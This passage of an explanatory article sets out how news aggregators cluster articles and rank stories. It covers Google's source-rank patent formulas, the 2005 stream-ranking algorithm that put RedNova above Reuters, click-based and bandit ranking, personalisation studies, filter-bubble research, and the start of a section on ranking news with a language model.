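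Software can merge such clusters later. Santos and colleagues' system did this as articles arrived, which cut the number of clusters from 1,023 to 812. Recall rose from 86.1 to 90.5, but precision fell from 92.6 to 89.7 because some merged clusters were about different events. Škvorc and colleagues merged clusters only once a day to save computing time. At an aggregator, that delay could leave a breaking story split for most of the day when readers want it.

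Slow developments fare worse, because a time limit can split their coverage into many separate stories. Suppose deaths among people in their forties rise steadily, adding 5,000 deaths a year in one country, and two articles a month cover the trend, about 15 days apart. With a ten-day limit, each article starts a new story, so the year produces 24 stories with one article each. A plane crash that kills 150 people, by contrast, might produce 300 articles in a day, all grouped into one large story.

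A longer limit would help, but it would also make it easier for coverage of this month's storm to merge with coverage of last month's. Some systems also need a minimum number of articles to form a story. In its tests, USTORY set this at 8 or 18, depending on the collection. Two of those collections contained only stories with at least 50 articles, so a system could score well on them and still miss every slow trend.

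*From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) explores tracking articles that fit no cluster, in case they are early signs of a larger topic. This is difficult because there are so many of them. Half of the Slovene articles were the only ones on their subject, including e-sports reports from a single website. A simple count of coverage would give one of those reports and an article about the rising death rate the same score of 1.

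## Ranking by coverage, speed and the standing of the source

Once the software has grouped the day's articles into stories, it has to rank the stories and choose an outlet to lead each one. Web search engines already ranked pages by counting the links pointing to them, but this works badly for news because hardly anyone has linked to an article that is ten minutes old. Early aggregators needed signals that were available sooner, such as how many outlets covered an event, how quickly each one reported it and how good the outlet's record was.

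Another Google patent, *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (Curtiss, Bharat and Schmitt, 2009), describes such signals in unusual detail. It explains how to give every publisher a score, called a source rank, and use it to move articles up or down. Bharat, an engineer, conceived Google News. Google applied for the patent in September 2003, a year after the service launched, and received US patent 7,577,655 in August 2009.

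### Thirteen measures of a publisher

The inventors write that people widely regard CNN and the BBC as high-quality sources, while local ones, "such as hometown news sources, may be of lower quality". They offer no evidence for this assumption. They list thirteen measures that could contribute to a source's rank. The scores in the table are made up, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Measure | How the software could get it | Farming newspaper | National broadcaster |
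|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Articles per week or month, without duplicates | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Length | Average length of an article | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Importance of coverage | Total size of the stories it covered | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Speed | Breaking-news score | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Clicks | How often readers choose its links when they see them | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Human opinion | Polls, evaluators' scores, prizes, the outlet's age | 0.5 | 0.8 |
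| Circulation | Print sales or website traffic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Staff | Number of different journalists' names in its articles | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bureaus | Number of news bureaus | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Original names | People, places and organisations missing from other reports | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Breadth | Number of topics it covers | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| International reach | Number of countries its visitors come from | 0.1 | 0.8 |
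| Writing | Automatic tests of spelling, grammar and reading level | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The inventors suggest several ways to combine the measures, including a weighted total and a simple average. The simple average here is 0.35 for the farming newspaper and 0.76 for the broadcaster. About half of the measures, including bureaus, breadth and circulation, mostly reflect an organisation's size, so a small newspaper can get a poor source rank even if its articles are accurate and well written.

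Another option is to use only each publisher's best measures, perhaps the top five. The inventors suggested this to include publishers with missing data, but it would also help specialists. The farming newspaper's score would rise to 0.76, against 0.90 for the broadcaster.

Several of the measures have become easy to fake since 2003. A content farm that puts 200 invented authors' names on its articles would appear to have a staff of 200. It can also use a language model to produce long articles on every topic with perfect spelling. Bureaus and prizes are harder to invent if someone checks them, but relying on them would favour large and long-established outlets even more.

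Google later described an approach more favourable to local news. In *Quantity and quality*, Jain (2007), a software engineer at Google News, announced that the service had begun "actively promoting high quality local reporting" and looking for outlets at the scene of a story. Jain explained that the best source on a national or international story was often one close to it. This approach suits the farming newspaper, which is close to the affected wheat. The announcement does not explain how the software recognised high-quality local reporting, and audits would be needed to measure how visible local outlets are.

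### The breaking-news score

To measure speed, the software takes the time of the first article in a cluster as the time of the event. It then scores each article by its delay:

breaking-news score = log(N ÷ T)

T is the time since the first article, and N is how long the event counts as breaking news. With N set at 180 minutes, an article that appears 30 minutes after the first gets log(180/30), or 1.79. The patent does not specify a type of logarithm, so these examples use natural ones. The first article gets log(N), since the software cannot divide by zero.

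| Minutes after the first article | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.19 |
| 10 | 2.89 |
| 30 | 1.79 |
| 90 | 0.69 |
| 180 or more | 0 |

The choice of units matters. The inventors give N as 3 hours in their example. If a programmer also measures T in hours, the first article gets log(3), or 1.10, but an article published half an hour later gets log(3 ÷ 0.5), or 1.79. The outlet that broke the story would then score lower than one that followed it.

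In one version, the software multiplies the score by the following factor, so that speed counts for more on big stories:

1 + log(cluster size)

On the invented day described earlier, a storm that closed a city's airports produced 410 articles, and a financial newspaper's scoop about a bank's hidden losses produced 12. The newspaper was first, so it gets 5.19 × (1 + log 12) = 18.1 for its scoop. An outlet that reported the storm 30 minutes after the first article gets 1.79 × (1 + log 410) = 12.6. The scoop gets the higher score even though the storm received far more coverage.

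An outlet's speed measure is the average of its articles' scores, so a site that invents its stories can outscore an honest newspaper. The site is always first because nobody else is reporting its stories. Each story forms a cluster of one article, where the multiplier is 1, so the site averages 5.19. An honest newspaper that is consistently 30 minutes behind on stories with five articles averages 4.7.

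Another version closes the loophole by ignoring clusters of 30 articles or fewer. In larger clusters, an outlet gains 30 points minus its article's position in the order of publication, so the fifth outlet to report the storm gets 25 points. The financial newspaper gets nothing for its scoop, because only 11 articles followed it. Taken literally, the formula also subtracts 70 points from the outlet that publishes the hundredth article on the storm, which would discourage late copying but also late, careful reporting.

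### How source rank moves an article

The software starts with a list of articles that it has already scored in some other way, for example by how well they match a search for "wheat rust". It then adjusts each score:

new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × source rank

The inventors give 0.8 and 0.2 as example weights and note that other values would work. With the example weights, the order of two articles can reverse.

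| Article | Old score | Source rank | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 + 0.04 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.48 + 0.18 | 0.66 |

Because the old score has four times the weight of source rank, B overtakes A whenever its lead in source rank is more than four times its deficit in the old score. B trails by 0.10 here, so it needs a lead of more than 0.40, and it has 0.70. Source rank therefore often decides the order of two good articles but rarely lifts an irrelevant article above a relevant one. The same method can reorder the articles inside a cluster, which is how the broadcaster's rewrite could rank above the farming newspaper's original report.

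Articles from publishers without a source rank keep their old scores. If an unrated blog's article also starts at 0.70, it stays there and finishes above both A and B. Under this rule, an unrated publisher does better than one with a bad record, and even a good outlet's article drops in score if the outlet's source rank is lower than the article's old score. An engineer would probably fix this by giving unrated publishers a default rank.

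Like the clustering patent, this one does not show what runs in production, and it offers several alternatives at almost every step. There is some indirect evidence that early aggregators used the same general ideas. In the mid-2000s, three computer scientists in Italy tested Google News, Yahoo News and similar services from outside and found anecdotal evidence that all of them used freshness, the authority of the source and the number of outlets repeating a story.

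### A ranking that updates with every article

The same researchers, Del Corso, Gullí and Romani, published their own complete algorithm in *Ranking a Stream of News* (2005). They wanted it to rank both articles and sources continuously, without recalculating everything whenever an article arrived. They built it in steps, testing each version on simple cases and fixing what went wrong.

They began with age. An article's rank halves after a fixed period, called the half-life. With a half-life of 24 hours, the rank after t hours is:

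rank = starting rank × 0.5^(t ÷ 24)

In the simplest version, every article starts with a rank of 1, which halves each day, and a source's rank is the sum of its articles' current ranks. The rank of a source that publishes once a day therefore approaches 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. Without this decay, the source's rank would keep growing forever.

This version treats an article from the Washington Post the same as one from an unknown site. The researchers therefore tried starting each article at a fixed share of its source's rank, but the ranks did not stabilise. Suppose the share is half, and a source's rank halves each day unless it publishes. A source that publishes once a day loses half its rank between articles and then gains half of what remains, which leaves it with 75% of the previous day's rank, so its rank falls towards zero. If it publishes twice a day, its rank grows by about 6% with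 each article, without limit.

They solved this by raising the source's rank to a power β between 0 and 1. When β is 0.5, this is the square root, so an article from a source with a rank of 100 starts at 10, while one from a source with a rank of 4 starts at 2. Strong sources still have an advantage, but a smaller one, and the ranks stabilize.

The next step was to reward coverage. A new article also gains rank from each earlier article that resembles it:

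starting rank = (source's rank)^β + the sum, over earlier articles, of decay × similarity × (earlier article's starting rank)^β

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. The decay is the fraction of its rank that an article keeps over the time between the two articles, so yesterday's coverage counts half as much as new coverage.

With this addition, a website that copied everything another site published would rank much higher than that site, because each copy gained rank from the original. To correct this, the researchers gave a source a bonus whenever other sources later published articles similar to its own. The bonus equals decay × similarity × (later article's starting rank)^β.

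In this example, the half-life is 24 hours and β = 0.5. The farming newspaper has a rank of 4 when it reports the wheat fungus. No similar articles exist, so its report starts at √4 = 2 and the newspaper's rank rises to 6. It publishes nothing else for 24 hours, and in that time its report falls to 1 and its own rank to 3. A national broadcaster with a rank of 9 then publishes an article with a similarity of 0.8 to the newspaper's report.

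| | Calculation | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster's article | √9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × √2 | 3.57 |
| Newspaper's article | 2 × 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Broadcaster | 9 + 3.57 | 12.57 |
| Newspaper | 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × √3.57 | 3.76 |

The broadcaster's article leads by a wide margin. The newspaper gets a bonus of 0.76, but its article gets none, because the researchers wanted new articles to rank above old ones. Being first helps the newspaper only with its next article, which starts at 1.94 instead of 1.73.

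### Why RedNova beat Reuters and the BBC

Del Corso and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 300,000 news items that their own search engine, comeToMyHead, had collected from more than 2,000 sources over two months in 2004. They divided the items into 13 categories. With a half-life of 24 hours and β = 0.2, the algorithm ranked these five sources highest for world news.

| Rank | Source | Items posted |
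|---|---|---|
| 1 | RedNova general | 3,154 |
| 2 | Yahoo World | 1,924 |
| 3 | Reuters World | 1,363 |
| 4 | Yahoo Politics | 900 |
| 5 | BBC News World | 1,368 |

RedNova also supplied seven of the ten highest-ranked world news articles of the whole period. The researchers called it the most authoritative source in the category, though they added in a footnote that an algorithm had produced the ranks, which did not express their own opinion.

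RedNova was a website with feeds on space and general news. Its name and subject suggest it was an earlier version of redOrbit, a Texas site about space, science, health and technology that launched in May 2003, but this is unconfirmed. At least some of its general news seems to have come from news agencies. Its top-ranked item, about an Israeli airstrike that killed a Hamas militant, had the same headline as a Yahoo item labelled "AP" (Associated Press). So the algorithm probably ranked a republisher above Reuters, which employs reporters around the world.

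Volume explains much of the result. Each new article raises its source's rank, so the source's next article starts with a higher rank. For a busy source whose articles are unlike any other source's, the equations imply that doubling output multiplies the source's rank by about 2.4 when β is 0.2, and by about 4 when β is 0.5. RedNova posted 2.3 times as many items as Reuters World, which alone would give it nearly three times the rank. Reuters was also disadvantaged because the software treated its general feed, with another 555 items, as a separate source.

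Republishing agency copy would have helped RedNova too, because such an item resembles the same report on many other sites and gains rank from every earlier version. If RedNova posted the report before Yahoo did, it also got the bonus intended for scoops, since the software had data only on who posted first, not on who had done the reporting.

Yahoo Politics ranked above the BBC with fewer items, 900 against 1,368, so volume alone did not decide the ranking. The researchers also found that changing the half-life and β made little difference to the order of the sources, and RedNova stayed first at the different settings they tried. They welcomed this stability because they had no way to find the best settings, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

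The researchers asked three people to judge whether top-ranked articles were relevant, and reported the results for US news, but nobody judged whether the top-ranked sources deserved their places. One simple test case may help explain the RedNova problem. In it, a source copied everything another source published, and the researchers considered the algorithm successful if the two got similar ranks. They had assumed that news would attract less spam than the rest of the web because it came from controlled sources. That was reasonable in 2005, but thousands of machine-written news sites have appeared since.

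The method in Google's patent has some protection against sites like RedNova. It counts only non-duplicate articles, so straight reprints would not raise a publisher's total. It also uses measures such as bureaus and prizes, which a site cannot improve by posting more often. These measures would probably have put Reuters and the BBC ahead of RedNova, but they also favour large organisations.

### The circularity of coverage

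Both systems treat coverage as evidence of importance. In Google's patent, an article's story size is the number of other distinct articles on the same subject. If 500 other articles report the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, each article about it has a story size of 500. The software adds up the story sizes of everything an outlet published in a period such as a week, or only of its 100 biggest stories, and uses the total as the third measure in the outlet's source rank.

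An outlet therefore gains rank by covering what others cover. The financial newspaper that exposed the bank gets 11 points for its scoop, because 11 other articles followed. If it also publishes a short item about the storm, it gets 409 points for that item, about 37 times as many, even if a reporter spent six months on the bank story and 20 minutes on the storm.

If no other outlet follows up an exclusive, its story size is zero. Suppose the farming newspaper spends a year investigating contaminated grain and no other outlet covers the story. The investigation adds nothing to the newspaper's importance score, and its source rank falls slightly relative to outlets that spent the time on popular stories. Its next investigation then starts lower on the page, where fewer editors will see it and follow it up. The strength of this feedback loop would depend on how heavily the ranking weights the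 measure and whether editors look to aggregators for ideas, and neither is known.

An exclusive that other outlets ignore loses less under the 2005 algorithm. It still starts with the rank its source has earned and misses only the extra rank that similar coverage would have brought. But a source that publishes only ignored exclusives never gets that bonus, so it too will fall behind outlets that cover the same stories as others.

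Relying on other outlets' coverage protects readers from invented stories like the Christmas murder on NewsBreak, because a story that only one outlet reports gets little weight. If only one website reports that a dam has failed, the most likely explanation may be that it has not. But software cannot use coverage alone to distinguish a false exclusive from a true one that other editors missed, ignored or could not afford to check. It needs other evidence, such as the outlet's record of accuracy, which the thirteen measures barely cover. Prizes and evaluators' opinions come closest, and none of the measures counts errors or corrections.

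### Attempts to reward original reporting

Google's patent does include one measure that favours articles that differ from the rest. The software looks for named entities (people, places and organisations) that appear in one outlet's article but not in the others in its cluster. A reporter who went to the scene will probably name people unknown to journalists who are rewriting other outlets' coverage.

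The count of original named entities became more prominent in later versions of the patent. A patent's claims are its legally binding part. The first claim of the 2009 patent requires the software to calculate story size from other outlets' coverage. The first claim of the 2019 version, *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles*, instead requires it to count original named entities.

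That does not prove Google changed its ranking, because the idea was already in the 2003 application and companies often rewrite claims to get a new patent on an old description. The Google Patents page for the 2015 version of *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* lists six US patents with this title, which Google applied for between 2003 and 2015. It gives 27 January 2026 as the expected expiry date of the last one, so other aggregators can probably use the method now.

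Whether original reporters benefit depends on which articles the software compares. The 2019 claim counts only names that are missing from other outlets' articles, so a scoop scores lower as others copy more of its names. Suppose the farming newspaper names two districts, a laboratory and the scientist who identified the fungus, and a broadcaster's rewrite repeats every name except the scientist's. The newspaper's score falls from 4 to 1. If the broadcaster had named the scientist too, it would have fallen to 0. A better version in the patent's description compares an article only with earlier ones. The newspaper then keeps all four points, as long as the software correctly identifies it as the first to publish.

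The measure may also do nothing for an exclusive that no other outlet follows up. In the patent's example, the software averages the number of original names only over articles with at least three related ones, so an ignored investigation would not count, however many new names it contained. Such a threshold makes sense because a hoaxer can invent any number of names. Original names are evidence that a text differs from others, which is weaker than evidence of reporting.

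In September 2019, about six weeks before it received the newest patent, Google announced that it would favour original reporting. Gingras (2019), Google's vice president for news, explained in *Elevating original reporting in Search* that Google usually showed the latest and most comprehensive version of a story. It would now keep articles it identified as significant original reporting in a highly visible position for longer. Nieman Lab's *Good stuff first* (2019) describes this as a change to the company's global search algorithm.

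Google also changed its instructions to the more than 10,000 people who rate its search results. It told them to give the highest rating to original reporting that revealed information people would not otherwise have known, and to consider whether the publisher had a history of such work or had won prizes like the Pulitzer. Google uses the ratings to check and improve its algorithms, but raters cannot move an individual article up or down. A rater's opinion of the farming newspaper therefore affects its ranking only if engineers find a signal that identifies similar work.

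The announcement was partly meant to correct an incentive that earlier rankings had created. Axios' *New Google rules aim to boost original reporting in search results* (2019) notes that rewriting other outlets' news had become a big part of the online news business, in part because of how publishers were rewarded. Rankings that favor the newest version of a story encourage this, since a rewrite is always newer than the original.

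The change came to ordinary search first. Search Engine Roundtable reported at the time that it had not yet reached Google News or Discover but soon would. According to Search Engine Land's *Google now gives more preference to original reporting in search*, Gingras said that original stories would also stay at the top of the news cluster for longer. That would help the farming newspaper in the example above, where the 2005 algorithm gave the broadcaster all the benefit of freshness.

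It is hard to know how well this worked. Gingras admitted that there was "no absolute definition of original reporting" and no absolute standard for measuring it. In the technology publication The Verge, Bohn and Hollister's *Google is changing its search algorithm to prioritize original news reporting* (2019) said that nobody outside Google really knew what the effects would be, and that people inside might not know either. More than four years later, Google News searches still returned the rewrites of 404 Media's investigation instead of the original, which was the kind of reporting Google had promised to favour, though one small outlet's experience cannot show how often this happens.

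### What Google discloses now

Google publishes a list of factors that influence ranking in Google News. In March 2026 the list had six factors and gave no weights or formulas. Some resemble ideas in the older work, though the matches in this table are guesses.

| Google's factor | Similar idea in the older work | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of content | The patent's "old score" | How Google measures a match |
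| Prominence | Story size | Whether reprints count |
| Authoritativeness | Source rank | Any publisher's score |
| Freshness | The half-life in the 2005 algorithm | How quickly articles lose rank |
| Usability | None | Which features of a site matter |
| Location and language | The 2007 preference for local reporting | When a local outlet beats a national one |

Google does not list originality as a factor, although it says on the same page that Google News aims to promote original journalism. It may count originality under another factor, such as authoritativeness. If so, a publisher cannot tell whether an exclusive will help that article, the outlet's general standing, or both. In personalised sections, a reader's interests also affect the order.

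Google says that it accepts no payment to improve a site's ranking, and that taking part in its advertising programmes has no effect. Because the company earns its money from advertising, people might suspect otherwise, and outsiders cannot directly confirm either claim.

Google doesn't publish the weights, and changing them can change the lead story, as in the example of the storm and the bank. Google could double the weight of any factor without changing its published list. A publisher whose traffic suddenly fell could ask for an explanation, but Google says on the page that it "can't provide much feedback regarding ranking".

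## Ranking by clicks and personal interests

Besides coverage and source rank, which depend on publishers, an aggregator can rank articles by readers' clicks, which start arriving within minutes. The basic measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an article divided by the number of times people saw it. If 10,000 people see a headline and 600 click on it, the rate is 6%, and the software can treat that as the chance that the next reader will click.

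Click rates are often low, so a large percentage gain can mean few extra clicks. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests, including one of 20 recommendation methods on Forbes.com in 2011 and 2012. The best method beat a list of popular articles by 37%, which raised the click rate from about 1% to 1.4%.

### Correcting for position

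People click more on whatever is at the top. In *Search engine effects on news consumption*, Ulloa and Kacperski (2022) recorded which Google results 280 people saw and chose over about two months. An article's position strongly predicted whether people clicked on it, but how often they had visited the outlet before had no detectable effect. People chose the top result 32% of the time when it was a news article and 47% of the time when it was something else, so they seem a little more selective about news.

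An aggregator that ignores this effect will keep its top story on top simply because it is there. One correction is to divide an article's clicks by the number of people who probably looked at its position. Suppose everyone looks at the first position and 40% look at the fifth. Out of 1,000 visitors, 80 click on the first article and 40 on the fifth. The corrected rates are 80/1,000, or 8%, and 40/400, or 10%, so the fifth article is more attractive.

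The aggregator has to run an experiment, such as swapping articles at random, to learn that 40% of people look at the fifth position. Yahoo and Google both found ways to compare articles or rankings without that estimate.

### How Yahoo tried out new articles

A new article has no clicks, so the software has to show it to some readers to measure how often they click on it. Each of those views could have gone to an article that already gets many clicks. Statisticians call this a bandit problem because it resembles a gambler's choice of which slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to keep playing.

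A simple solution is to show a random article to perhaps 5% of visitors and the most-clicked article to everyone else. But this wastes views on articles that have already failed. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed an algorithm called LinUCB, which favours articles it knows little about:

score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the reader, and θ is a list of weights learned from earlier clicks on the article. Multiplying them gives the estimated chance of a click. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records what kinds of readers have already seen the article, so the bonus shrinks as similar readers see it. The designer chooses α, which scales the bonus.

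If every reader belongs to exactly one group, the formula becomes much simpler:

score = clicks ÷ (views + 1) + α ÷ √(views + 1)

The software counts clicks and views separately for each group. In this invented example, α is 0.2.

| Group | Article | Clicks | Views | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Wheat fungus | 10 | 99 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Farmers | Film star | 12 | 399 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
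| Film fans | Wheat fungus | 0 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Film fans | Film star | 900 | 9,999 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.092 |

The next farmer sees the fungus article. The next film fan sees it too, because three views by film fans without a click are too few to rule it out. If that film fan also ignores it, its score falls to 0.2 ÷ √5, or 0.089, and the film star article returns to the top. With α at 0.1, the fungus article would have scored only 0.05 after three views and would not have got a fourth.

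Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page, which featured one article in a large slot. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo filled the slot with an article picked at random. The researchers counted clicks only in that slot, so an article's position on the page could not affect the comparison. They then replayed about 36 million of these visits, had LinUCB choose an article for each, and kept only the visits where it chose the article the visitor had seen.

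A method that ignored readers' interests and mostly showed the most popular article got 1.60 times as many clicks as random selection. LinUCB, which personalised its choices, got 1.80 times as many, or 12.5% more than the popularity method. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore came from popularity. Personalisation helped more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a second version of LinUCB beat the popularity method by 20%.

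The result is old and comes from favourable conditions. Yahoo's editors had picked the pool of articles, so the software could not promote anything they had rejected. The replay also treated each visit as independent, so it could not show whether people who clicked on disappointing articles stopped coming back.

### How Google News learned readers' interests

*Google News Personalization*, by Google engineers Das, Datar and colleagues (2007), describes an early system. Signed-in readers who had turned on their search history saw three recommended stories below the ordinary top stories. The software looked for readers with similar habits and recommended what they had clicked on, a method called collaborative filtering. It did not analyse the text of the articles.

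The software measured the overlap between two readers' clicks the way duplicate detection compares two texts. If one reader clicked on four stories and another on five, with three in common, they clicked on six different stories in total, so their similarity was three out of six, or 0.5. Comparing every pair among millions of readers would have taken too long, so the software sorted readers into groups with a technique called MinHash. In a single sorting, the chance that two readers land in the same group equals their similarity.

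To make the groups tighter, the engineers required readers to match in two to four sortings at once. With three sortings, two readers with a similarity of 0.5 match 12.5% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.1 match only 0.1% of the time. The engineers repeated the process 10 to 20 times to avoid missing too many good matches. After ten rounds, the first pair has a 74% chance of sharing at least one group, and the second pair has about a 1% chance.

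A story's score depended on how many people in the reader's groups had clicked on it, with recent clicks counting more. The software combined this score with two others, one from another grouping method and one from a count of which stories the same people tended to open.

The engineers tested the system by mixing its recommendations with recently popular stories in a single list. They took one story from each source in turn and alternated which source went first, so that neither benefited more from the top position. Over five to six months and millions of users, the personalised recommendations got 38% more clicks on average than the popular stories. The popular stories occasionally got more clicks, for instance when Tom Cruise and Katie Holmes became a couple.

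Collaborative filtering was slow to recommend new stories, because somebody had to click on them first. It also recommended entertainment news to people who never read any. Liu, Pedersen and Dolan therefore added a profile of each reader's interests and combined it with what other readers were currently clicking on (*Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior*, 2010).

Holzleitner and colleagues report a 34-day test of this version with 10,000 users. Clicks on recommended stories were 30% higher than with the older method, but the click-through rate for the whole homepage did not increase, so the recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other sections. People did visit the site 14% more often, which suggests they found the new version more useful.

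Both papers describe Google News as it was more than 15 years ago. Google now says that everyone in the same country with the same language settings gets the same top stories, which its software identifies mainly from what publishers are writing about. The "For you" tab and Google Discover are personalised, based on the reader's chosen interests and past activity. The distinction is unclear for "Local news" and "Your topics", which Google's help page lists both among the sections where everyone gets the same subjects and among the personalised ones.

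Discover is also starting to rely less on clicks alone. In August, Loew (2026) announced in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that people would soon be able to tell Discover in their own words what they wanted to see more or less of.

Google has said that its systems do not try to infer users' political views. But someone who opens mostly articles from one conservative newspaper may still get a more conservative page, because the software recommends more from that newspaper.

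### What the POPROX team could not find in the research

A team from four American universities tried to use published research to build POPROX, a news recommender that went live in January 2025. It emails subscribers a daily personalised selection of Associated Press articles and lets other researchers run experiments on the service. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes several common features for which the team found little help in the literature.

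POPROX had no simple way to choose the day's top news. The Associated Press supplies a top ten for each of several topics, such as US news and sport, but no overall list. Many news apps have both a shared "Top News" section and a personalised one, yet the researchers found few methods for combining the two. The usual way to estimate an event's importance is to count how many outlets cover it, which doesn't work for a service with only one source. POPROX therefore sends each subscriber a single personalised list, and the team acknowledges that this could create a filter bubble to some degree.

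Another problem was how to use the interests that subscribers state by rating 14 topics on a five-point scale. The team found no published news recommender that used such ratings. The model it had adopted learns from the headlines people click on, so the researchers fed it topic descriptions as if they were headlines. They had no good way to decide how much weight to give stated interests relative to clicks, and they still judge the results largely by reading them.

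Many subscribers also read the headlines in the email and never click, so the software has no way to distinguish satisfied readers from bored ones. The team sends short weekly surveys to find out, but very few people answer them.

### Do aggregators create filter bubbles?

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the idea that personalisation hides opposing views from people without their knowledge. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (*Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, 2016) distinguish personalisation that people choose, such as following a topic, from personalisation that a service applies for them. Pariser's worry is mainly about the second kind.

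Studies of Google News have found little sign of such bubbles. In 2018, Mario Haim, Andreas Graefe and Hans-Bernd Brosius reported two small German studies using Google accounts with invented personalities and interests. Personalisation based on the accounts' behaviour had only small effects on the variety of content. Nechushtai and Lewis (2018), in *What Kind of News Gatekeepers Do We Want Machines to Be*, asked 168 people to search Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign, using their own accounts, and report the first five stories. People with different politics got very similar results, but the study did not test the sections that Google personalises most. *No Filter Bubbles* reports an experiment comparing personalised and unpersonalised profiles on news aggregators, in which personalisation changed the diversity of news by an estimated 8–12%, a modest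 effect in either direction.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), published in Nature in 2023. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google Search showed them during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked on and which websites they visited overall. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table, based on the preprint, shows the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

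| News sites compared | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in their Google results | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Sites they clicked on in those results | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.21 | 0.13 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about the same as the difference between the New York Times and the Washington Post, while the gap in what they visited was larger, about the same as the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. That year, 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable sites.

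Scientific American's *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online* overstates the finding. The bottom row includes visits that began on Facebook or in other ranked feeds, so it doesn't measure only free choice. People also type their own queries into a search engine, whereas a news feed selects the subjects for them.

Search can widen the range of news sites people visit. Ulloa and Kacperski found that their participants visited about nine news sites each on average without going through Google. Visits from Google Search added almost three more sites per person, but increased the total number of news visits by only 2%.

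In the newest field experiment on a news page, Holzleitner and colleagues spent a month comparing the usual ranking at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten with a version in which a personalised algorithm supplied 20% of each article's score. Readers of the personalised version scrolled less, clicked more and spent longer on the articles they opened. They also read a wider range of articles and concentrated less on the most popular ones. The filter-bubble theory predicts the opposite. Personalisation probably had this effect because a common ranking steers everybody towards the same few stories.

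The experiment tested a small amount of personalisation on articles from a newspaper with its own editors. It therefore provides little evidence about a feed like Discover, which personalises far more and draws on far less carefully chosen material. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, Aftenposten's parent company.

### Do clicks show what readers value?

People who defend clicks as a measure point out that the main alternative, asking readers what they want, is unreliable. Markus Prior showed in 2009 that American surveys had overstated the audience for network television news about threefold, compared with audience meters. People may similarly say they want more foreign news and then not open it.

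What readers click on also changes with important events. Pablo Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein compared the stories that journalists featured on 20 news sites in seven countries with the stories readers clicked on most. Journalists favoured politics and economics more than readers did, but the gap narrowed around elections and political crises. The Aftenposten result also supports the defenders, since people read the personalised articles for longer instead of clicking and leaving.

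Critics reply that people click for reasons that have little to do with value, and skip things they care about. Tim Groot Kormelink and Irene Costera Meijer watched and interviewed 56 Dutch news users, and in 2018 listed 30 considerations behind their decisions to click or not. Some people skipped important stories because the headline had told them enough. Google's engineers, who treated a click as a vote for a story, had already noted in 2007 that the extracts on Google News were often so informative that interested readers had no need to click.

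Clicks can be a poor guide to whether people will finish an article, and even to a company's income. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app, in which low-quality articles often attracted many clicks but people were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles, sales through the advertisements shown among them rose.

In a 2025 study using data from 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues examined whether Twitter, now X, gave users what they said they wanted when it ranked posts by clicks and similar signals. They showed users posts that the platform's algorithm had selected this way, along with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The political posts chosen by the algorithm were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer them. Twitter is a social network, not a news aggregator, but in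 the NewsLens experiments people regularly opened articles from outlets they distrusted, which suggests that clicks on news can also differ from what people want.

Critics of ranking by clicks alone have the better case. A reader decides whether to click before reading the article, so a click is good evidence that the headline was interesting but weak evidence that the article was worth reading. An aggregator can improve its ranking by also counting how many readers finish each article. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two headlines, one about a film star and one about a fungus. The film star article gets 100 clicks and 20% of those readers finish it, while the fungus article gets 40 clicks and 70% finish. The film star article gets more clicks, but more people finish the fungus article (28 compared with 20).

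Reading time is also a biased measure, because a flood warning that takes ten seconds to read may be the most useful item of the day. Whether people return to the service next month is probably a better sign of satisfaction, but it is known too late to rank this morning's news and does not show which article brought them back.

All these signals come from the aggregator's own readers. If the wheat fungus threatens harvests in countries where the service has no readers, the people with the most at stake have no effect on where the story appears.

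## Asking a language model what is important

A language model can judge an article before anyone has clicked on it or a second outlet has followed it up, so it could put a story about the wheat fungus on the front page of a service with no readers in the affected countries. News Minimalist ranks its stories with a language model, and its developer has publicly explained many of his choices.

### How News Minimalist arrives at a score

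Vadim Yakhin, a software engineer in Vancouver, first tried the idea in early 2023 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. It gave high scores to tragic personal stories, and rewriting the instructions did not help. GPT-4, released that March, followed instructions much better. Yakhin launched the service soon afterwards and has changed it a good deal since.

| Date | Model | Articles a day | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
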